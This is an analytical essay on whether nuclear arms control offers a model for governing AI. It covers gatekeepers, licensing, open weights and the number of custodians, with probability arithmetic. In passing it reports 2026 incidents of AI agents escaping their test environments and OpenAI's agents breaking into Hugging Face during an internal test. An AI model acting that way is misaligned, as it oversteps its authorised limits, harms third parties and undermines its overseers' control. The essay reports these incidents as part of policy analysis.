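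Civilian and military nuclear work overlap, but some activities are much more worrying than others. Klyman and Piliero note that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel. They overstate the case by saying that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since Japan does it to make reactor fuel. Still, inspectors know which plants to look for. AI models have no comparable dividing line, so their developers vet users instead.

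A government that made all AI as hard to obtain as enriched uranium would also give up much greater benefits than one that restricted enrichment. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to Horowitz and Kahn, while AI has uses in almost every industry.

AI compares most favourably with nuclear weapons and pathogens on defence. No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, so nuclear powers threaten to retaliate instead. Vaccines work against many diseases but may arrive too late for the first victims. An AI model's hacking ability, by contrast, can also serve as a defence, because software owners can use it to repair their software. This advantage does not extend to every harm from AI, since people would still need a vaccine if a model helped someone make a new pathogen.

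Horowitz and Kahn also note that even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance. A defender with a somewhat better model may therefore stay ahead of attackers, and a delay of a few months can be useful if defenders take advantage of it.

How easily a developer can reverse a release depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could switch Fable off for every customer, and no laboratory has that control over an escaped virus. But when someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, Meta could not recall the copies. Public weights are harder to contain than the SARS virus that escaped in Beijing in 2004, which health officials stopped by finding the people it had infected.

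### What scholars use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched academic databases and the web for work that uses nuclear history to advise on AI. She selected 43 works, on four subjects:

- the early years of the bomb and the first attempts to control it
- strategy between rival states
- international institutions and treaties
- safety regulation within countries.

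She found that many authors' arguments do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. Another team combined a model of the nuclear arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger because developers who feel safer may release immature systems sooner.

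Other authors look for mistakes to avoid. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable understanding about AI.

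A third use is to make ambitious proposals respectable. Officials in 1946 seriously discussed international ownership of all fissile material, so scholars can propose an international monopoly on computing power without seeming absurd. One group in the review suggests a milder "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a way to share the benefits.

The most popular model is an "IAEA for AI", but most works that examine it also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI develops faster than institutions do, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Several authors would rather combine functions from different bodies.

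Hatz found more optimism about regulation within countries, where the usual precedent is nuclear power stations rather than nuclear weapons. One proposal would require AI developers to demonstrate in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as operators of nuclear plants do. This seems one of the easier ideas to apply to AI, because it puts the burden of proof on the company and does not require anyone to count copies of a model.

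Hatz makes a good case that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But she included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so authors who thought the comparison pointless were unlikely to be among the 43. Her review is evidence about how scholars reason, and cannot show that any of their proposals would work. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check how it would have turned out under different policies.

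### Aircraft, nuclear materials or neither

Dario Amodei thinks AI is best compared for now to cars, aircraft and medicines, which the economy needs but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

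Amodei expects that the strongest AI systems may threaten all of humanity, perhaps quite soon, and he would compare them to nuclear materials only at that point. He does not want to write rules for that stage yet. He thinks that if Congress had passed rules in 2023 or 2024, they might have imposed pointless duties on companies while missing the real risks.

Aviation is a good precedent for AI as long as accidents are small enough to learn from. Regulators have learned a great deal from crashes, but nobody could rely on that method for a technology that might kill millions of people the first time it failed. Under Amodei's approach, someone has to notice when AI has become that dangerous, and a company that sells the models has reasons to notice late. Amodei also wants to give the government the power to block a model's release, but that would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging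 Face a month after he published the essay, because they were still in a test.

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, takes Amodei's warning as a reason to act at once. He points out that governments bar companies from owning nuclear weapons and require years of trials before they can sell medicines. He argues that if AI may be as dangerous as its makers say, states should both control and own it. He doubts that companies or countries racing each other can regulate themselves, since each expects to lose if it stops first.

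The precedent is less simple than that, because contractors have long run American nuclear weapons plants for the government, which has still had to supervise them despite public ownership. Daalder also concedes that the barriers to building a bomb are high and visible, while those to building advanced AI are falling every month. This difference weakens his remedy, because a state that owned one AI company would control that company's models but not those of the next developer to catch up.

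The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the comparison is leading to misguided policy, though she finds parts of it useful. She thinks it rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An AI company's chief executive can decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. An American president has sole authority over nuclear weapons but is at least elected and can be impeached by Congress, whereas a chief executive is unelected and answers to investors.

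The main argument for sole authority over nuclear weapons is the need for speed. This does not apply to AI companies, which prepare a release over weeks or months. An outside body would have time to examine the decision, so the case for requiring a second signature is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Gibbons's other objection concerns what the Pentagon calls "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under control. Armies try to keep nuclear weapons away from almost everyone, while AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. She accepts that if models are as dangerous as some experts claim, companies should guard them as closely as warheads, but she doubts that this is possible. Her description fits ordinary AI products better than the models that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in 2026, although the companies gave more customers access to those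 models within months.

In September 2026 the journal *Foreign Affairs* published a broader attack on the comparison, which the Azerbaijani site Minval carried in Russian. Its two authors accept that history is a useful place to start, but not that it offers a template. They argue that people who want to copy the nuclear order give it too much credit:

- Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes because of the cost.
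- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.
- Libya gave way to prolonged American and British pressure.
- India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it.

The authors also credit luck for some of the 81 years without nuclear war, citing the narrow escapes of the Cuban missile crisis. They add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, but did no large-scale harm and had little to do with most people's lives. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, also stresses that models, unlike the material for a bomb, can be copied, transferred and adapted.

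This history is a fair corrective, and it fits the doubts about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved by itself, but the treaty still has some value as a precedent. If alliances, threats and high costs did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, anyone proposing a similar regime for AI has to explain what would take their place. The cost of the strongest models might do so for a while, but matching last year's models keeps getting cheaper.

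Several earlier critics had rejected the nuclear model altogether. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the hope of building a nuclear-style institution quickly enough "likely a pipe dream". *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, warned that treating AI like a nuclear strike could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous.

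Horowitz and Kahn develop this criticism furthest. They describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition and, in their view, nothing in AI does. They prefer models such as the American drug regulator and the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation, which puts them close to Amodei's position for the present.

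Horowitz and Kahn are right that nobody can apply non-proliferation to AI as a whole. But a gatekeeper can restrict one dangerous function and leave the rest alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with hacking. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn thought it uncertain whether AI helped unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction. That question is still unsettled, but the flaws that Mythos found leave much less doubt about hacking. Their point about substitutes has held up better, since rivals to Mythos have appeared.

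### Which lessons need scarcity

Some methods of controlling nuclear weapons depend on the material being scarce. Inspectors can detect a loss because material is missing, and a thief who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can't turn it into enough for ten. With AI, a single thief can give everyone a copy of the weights by publishing them. Suppose five companies each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of losing their weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 5 per cent in one year and 40 per cent in ten (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Guarding weights is therefore more likely to keep a capability secret for a year than for good.

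Tracking chips also depends on scarcity, though this scarcity is temporary. Tracking can help governments find large training projects while these still need huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. If developers learn to do the same training with far fewer chips, governments will lose this way of finding them. Tracking has never offered much protection against someone running a stolen model.

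The lessons about people and organisations apply to AI much better. Requiring two employees to approve access to a model's weights is a weak safeguard if one will go along with the other, as it is in a missile silo. Managers under pressure to meet a release date may ignore warnings, as the owners of the drains at Pirbright did to save money. An inspector who depends on the inspected company has the same conflict of interest whether the company keeps bacteria or software. These failures can happen however hard or easy the technology is to copy, but easy copying makes them more serious because a custodian may have no second chance.

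Rules about behaviour can also work when the technology isn't scarce. Trager argues that the ban on biological weapons had some value despite the enormous Soviet violation. Hardly any state now claims to have them, and scientists cannot openly admit to working on them. Klyman and Piliero offer the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a similar model. The American and Soviet navies kept their ships but agreed not to manoeuvre them dangerously close to each other and to give advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could similarly notify each other of large AI training runs. Such an agreement would do little against a state that cheated in secret, but it would not require anyone to count copies of a file.

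## Whether trust in gatekeepers is naive

In his essay *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", his programme to speed up inventions that protect people and spread power widely, such as air filters and secure software, instead of relying on a central authority. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that putting all the power into one organisation was among the "very naive default solutions" to the dangers of AI.

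Critics of gatekeeping mainly object that power and money corrupt custodians, that custodians appoint themselves, that restricted capabilities spread anyway, and that wide access would strengthen defenders.

### Power and money corrupt custodians

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), against an early proposal to license the developers of the strongest models. He noted that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, will never do harm, so a regulator who demands such a guarantee for AI must keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service. The developer's staff would still have full access. If AI became extremely powerful, people who wanted power would try to get into the companies that had this access, or into the government departments that licensed them.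 Howard expected organisations founded to benefit society to end up chasing profits like any other company.

Buterin adds in *d/acc* that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and he expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good example of what he fears, because the government ran it while officially banning such weapons.

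Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, rejects the idea that the "good guys must win" and take charge. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He accepts that the risks of AI are real, as were the Soviet spies of the 1950s and the terrorists of the 2000s, but he thinks Americans later realised they had given up too much freedom to fight those earlier threats.

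Supporters of gatekeeping can accept most of this, because it argues for restraining custodians, not necessarily for giving everyone access. Nuclear inspections and the two-person rule exist because their designers did not assume that custodians were good. In 2026, OpenAI's managers reportedly put a release schedule ahead of monitoring, which supports the critics' point about money. But OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused profitable work that year, which shows that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure.

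Effective restraints are hard to design, however. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to be able to overrule the company's commercial interests. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining its reasons in detail. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Buterin thought the arrangement had failed because it let a handful of unaccountable people make major decisions based on secret information. Yet the board was also too weak to enforce its decision.

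A few people think that concentrated power over artificial superintelligence (ASI) might turn out well. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, disputes the saying that power corrupts. It argues that past rulers behaved badly largely because they had rivals, feared for their lives, needed other people's labour and heard lies from their advisers. A ruler with an obedient and truthful superintelligence would have none of these problems, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and would have centuries in which to become wiser. Since most people wish others more good than harm, the post gives a guess of 90 to 99 per cent for the chance of a good outcome and 1 to 10 per cent for the chance of a very bad one.

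The contributor admits that these numbers are guesses and would prefer to slow AI development if that were possible. One reader replied that the argument amounts to saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader added that rulers who hurt people for a small profit or pleasure are not good people misled by circumstances.

A serious weakness in the optimistic argument is that nobody has ever held such secure power, so there is no historical evidence of how it would change a person. If the guess is wrong, nobody could remove the ruler. The argument also offers little reason to trust today's custodians, because AI companies and nuclear states have rivals and, according to the contributor's theory, rivalry makes people worse.

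### Custodians choose themselves

Howard noticed that many of the people who wrote the licensing proposal had links to OpenAI and Google, the kind of company that would get the first licences. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, so established companies would have a strong reason to influence it. Officials who did not understand AI would have to rely on those companies for advice. The same problem arises more directly when companies act as gatekeepers themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI decided that their own models were dangerous and then decided who could use them.

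Letting the public choose a custodian may not solve the problem, because people may not trust any of the candidates. In 2023 Buterin ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather let one group have a ten-year monopoly on highly advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everybody. The group was a company, a government or an international body. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

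The polls were small, and the respondents were probably mostly Buterin's followers, many of whom distrust central authority. The polls also offered only two options. The results suggest that a monopoly would be unpopular even under an international body, but they don't show what people think of several competing companies that vet their customers.

Some gatekeepers inevitably select themselves, because whoever makes a discovery is the first to control it. Outsiders can still judge whether those gatekeepers later let others check their work and overrule them. A company that claims to be careful but refuses such checks gives the public little reason to believe it.

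Self-selection is also a problem for open release. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a decision for everyone, including people who would have objected. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why such decisions tend to go wrong even when everybody means well. Suppose several groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Since any one group can act alone, the most optimistic group decides the outcome, and its judgment is the most likely to be too favourable.

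Suppose ten groups each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one group releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If they agreed to release it only when at least six of them judged it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 3 in a million.

Both figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading test, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 5 per cent with or without a vote. The 40 per cent figure also assumes that no group learns from the others' caution. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that a group that is alone in wanting to act should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong.

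This advice has a drawback, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Two pathologists secretly kept tissue samples from Sverdlovsk on their own initiative, and the samples helped expose the anthrax release. But keeping the samples allowed others to examine them later, whereas publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone if others judge it a mistake.

### Restricted capabilities spread anyway

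Howard thought it pointless to try to control who has AI. Someone can steal a copy of a model from a company through blackmail, bribery or hacking. Training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2023, which many large companies and almost all governments could afford. Volunteers could also pool their gaming computers to train one. In his view, enforcing the restrictions would require surveillance of every computer and air strikes on unauthorised data centres. Without these, criminals and rich organisations would have the full models and the public would not.

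Later events supported him on cost. In *d/acc*, Buterin points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model in 2024 for a reported $6 million. California's main AI bill that year would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In the essay's Chinese edition, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

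The easiest way to judge how long a gatekeeper's lead lasts is to look at open-weight models, because anyone can have a capability once it appears in one. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, on an index that combines many tests of ability. In June 2026 the Stimson Center cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's longer estimate of six to nine months. By his estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, which was announced in April, would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

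Neither figure directly measures the gap in hacking ability. A model can catch up on general tests but still lag in the skills that most worry a custodian, or the reverse. But both figures suggest that restricting a model gains months rather than decades.

A gatekeeper's lead of a few months can make a difference if defenders use it. If the owners of important software repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired 49 per cent after three months, 74 per cent after six and 87 per cent after nine. The lead is most valuable at the beginning, when many flaws remain, and it achieves nothing if the owners don't install the repairs. In 2026 repairs were slower than discoveries, so defenders probably got less out of Anthropic's head start than they could have.

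Releasing a model is also harder to reverse than restricting it, which is a good reason to start by restricting it when nobody knows how dangerous it is.

Restrictions can also become hard to reverse if companies and officials come to depend on them. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. But the center fears that less well-meaning companies will use the precedent to control who gets AI and which answers people receive. Gatekeepers could address part of this concern by giving each restriction an expiry date and justifying any renewal.

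### Wide access strengthens defenders

Most people are not malicious, and Howard thought most would use powerful AI to create and protect. He asked readers whether they would feel safer if the world's best specialists in computer security and biological weapons could study the strongest models, or if only a handful of people at one company could. Computer security experts have long warned against relying on secrecy, because hidden flaws tend to stay unfixed. Much of the internet runs on software whose code anyone can inspect.

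The Stimson Center makes a similar case for open AI models, arguing that a large and varied community may notice problems that one company's limited staff miss. Open models are also cheaper to adapt to local languages and needs, which matters to countries that American developers neglect. Customers made many repairs in 2026 with Claude Security, which ran on a publicly available model, and this gives the Center's view some support.

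But a large number of well-meaning users does not guarantee safety if a few attackers can do enough damage, and even one would-be attacker per million people would be thousands worldwide. The well-meaning majority can protect everyone only if its defences work quickly and reach almost everywhere.

This is more plausible for software than for biology. A programmer can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a disease keeps spreading while scientists develop a vaccine. If an outbreak starts with one infection and the number doubles every five days, there will be about 1,000 infections after 50 days and about a million after 100. An AI model that halved the time to develop a vaccine would be extremely valuable, but an attacker who used the same model to start several outbreaks at once could cancel much of the benefit.

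Buterin's answer is to build defences that work before a vaccine is ready. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Most buildings already filter their air, pocket testers warn people when the virus is present, and enough people put on masks or stay at home. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number and masks cut the remainder by 40 per cent, each patient infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

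However, those filters only help if somebody installs them before an attack. Wide access to a dangerous model would help attackers immediately, while installing the filters could take many years. Buterin's programme could therefore eventually make gatekeeping in biology less important, but it is not much of a reason to abandon gatekeeping now.

The forum contributor who defends concentrated power doubts that defences can keep up with AI systems far beyond today's. If many people had AI that could invent new weapons, defenders would need a countermeasure to every weapon in advance. Stopping people from developing such weapons would require close surveillance of computers and factories everywhere, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent. The contributor still thinks that publishing the weights of current models probably makes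 the world safer.

### How many holders are safest

Some arithmetic helps compare the critics' fear of abuse with the gatekeepers' fear of leaks. Over T years, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one theft or other serious failure among n holders becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ, where p is still each holder's yearly chance. If p is 0.1 per cent and T is 30 years, the chance is about 6 per cent for two holders and 78 per cent for 50.

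The formula assumes that failures are independent, both between holders and from year to year. If all 50 holders used the same faulty software and always failed together, the chance would be the same as for one holder, about 3 per cent. The formula also gives every holder the same p, although the fiftieth organisation to acquire a technology is probably less careful than the first. And it gives only the chance of at least one failure. That suits AI models and pathogens better than plutonium, because a thief who steals a model or pathogen once can make copies.

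Two holders look much safer so far, but if they had almost all of a powerful technology they might abuse it, alone or together, whereas each of 50 holders would face 49 others with the same technology. Suppose, generously, that 50 holders could never abuse it this way. Their risk of a leak is 78 − 6 = 72 percentage points higher than that of two holders. If abuse is exactly as bad as a leak, two holders are still the better choice unless their chance of abusing the technology over the 30 years exceeds 72 per cent.

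Abuse could be much worse than a leak, however, because a custodian with overwhelming power might be impossible to remove. The threshold falls in proportion:

| How bad abuse is compared with a leak | Chance of abuse above which 50 holders are safer |
|---|---|
| equally bad | 72% |
| 10 times as bad | 7.2% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.7% |

If abuse is ten times as bad, the ranking reverses at about 7 per cent, which is within the forum contributor's guess of a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad outcomes under a single ruler. That guess can't settle the question for real custodians, because it was about an imaginary ruler with a superintelligence. But it shows that someone can be fairly optimistic about concentrated power and still have reason to prefer many holders.

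The result also depends on how safely ordinary holders can keep the technology. If p were ten times lower, at 0.01 per cent, the chance of a leak over 30 years would be about 14 per cent with 50 holders and 0.6 per cent with two. If abuse were ten times as bad as a leak, the threshold for abuse would then fall to 1.3 per cent. Gatekeeping is easiest to justify when most holders would be careless and a single leak would be catastrophic, and hardest when the technology would give its custodian power over everyone else.

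### Alternatives to a few gatekeepers

Openness requires the least trust in any one institution. Howard would let anyone develop and share AI models but regulate how people use them. Companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and pass safety checks before making the riskiest connections. If criminals could use desktop DNA machines to make a pathogen, he would secure those machines, which he considered a much smaller task than restricting all the world's computers.

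Howard's distinction between development and use has become harder to defend. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm until somebody uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Howard could reasonably count a test as use, but a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to it. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 per cent, which few people would be as comfortable relying on now.

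Resilience means making attacks less harmful, whoever has the technology. The Stimson Center wants governments to spend more on repairing software and on detecting break-ins by looking for unusual behaviour, which can reveal an attack even when nobody knew about the software flaw it used. It criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million in 2027 from the agency that protects American infrastructure from hackers. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI system takes over that equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give thousands of organisations a reason to improve their security, though it would also punish some victims of break-ins.

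Resilience is useful whether or not gatekeepers can be trusted, so governments don't have to choose between resilience and gatekeeping. The Stimson Center worries that the two will compete for money and attention. That is a fair concern, but governments benefit most from a gatekeeper's head start when they use it to build resilience.

Delay for everyone removes the privilege that critics dislike. Buterin's version is a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. It would work like this:

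1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into home computers.
2. Each week, the hardware needs fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the three bodies cannot keep one country's computers running while they stop another's.
4. If any of the three refuses to sign, all the machines stop.

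Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which he thinks rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. If somebody has to restrict AI, he would rather they restrict everyone equally.

The three signatures make the scheme much better at stopping AI than at keeping it running. They protect well against one corrupt or careless body that wants to carry on. If each body had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly signing in an emergency, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But because each body has a veto, the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, and one body can shut AI down by mistake. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to sign when there was no emergency, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

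It would also need the cooperation of every important chip maker, and it would not stop machines that already exist. Buterin regards it as a temporary measure. He thinks delay means losing large benefits, because technology has done so much good, and that whoever cheats most on a general slowdown gets ahead.

Public ownership, which Ivo Daalder recommends for the most dangerous AI, would remove investors who want quick returns but not ambition, secrecy or war. A state that owned its AI developer would have to inspect itself, as the American health and agriculture departments once did with their own laboratories. Barak opposes leaving advanced AI to governments as much as he opposes leaving it to a few companies. The case for public ownership is stronger where voters, courts and a free press can restrain the government, but even there, secrecy about a weapon can keep all three from learning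 what is happening.

The remaining alternative is to have several custodians who check each other, which is close to what Barak wants when he says that "no one entity should be in charge". Buterin has tried to maintain a similar balance in Ethereum, where one program for running the network once had a share of more than 70 per cent. That share fell below 45 per cent only because people worked to reduce it. He doubts that such a balance would last between superintelligent AI systems. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI systems improve at an accelerating rate, a developer with a small lead will pull further ahead until the others can no longer restrain it.

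Even without that problem, each extra custodian with a complete copy of the technology is another place it can leak from. Custodians can reduce this risk by sharing control of one copy. The table below compares the arrangements over 30 years, with p at 0.1 per cent. It assumes that each custodian has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse its power, and that a group of custodians can abuse the technology only if a majority agrees. It also assumes that abuse is ten times as bad as a leak, so harm is the chance of a leak plus ten times the chance of abuse.

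| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Chance of abuse | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one custodian | 3% | 10% | 1.03 |
| five custodians, each with a copy | 14% | 0.9% | 0.22 |
| 50 custodians, each with a copy | 78% | almost 0% | 0.78 |
| five custodians sharing one copy | 3% | 0.9% | 0.12 |

Five custodians do better than either one or 50, and sharing one copy is best. The advantage depends on the custodians being independent. Five companies with the same investors, or five agencies under the same president, might all go wrong together. The results in the table also depend on three honest custodians being able to stop two dishonest ones. With a shared copy, they could do this by withholding their keys, as long as nobody had secretly made another copy. If each custodian had its own copy, the honest ones would need some other way to stop the dishonest ones, who would already have everything they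 needed.
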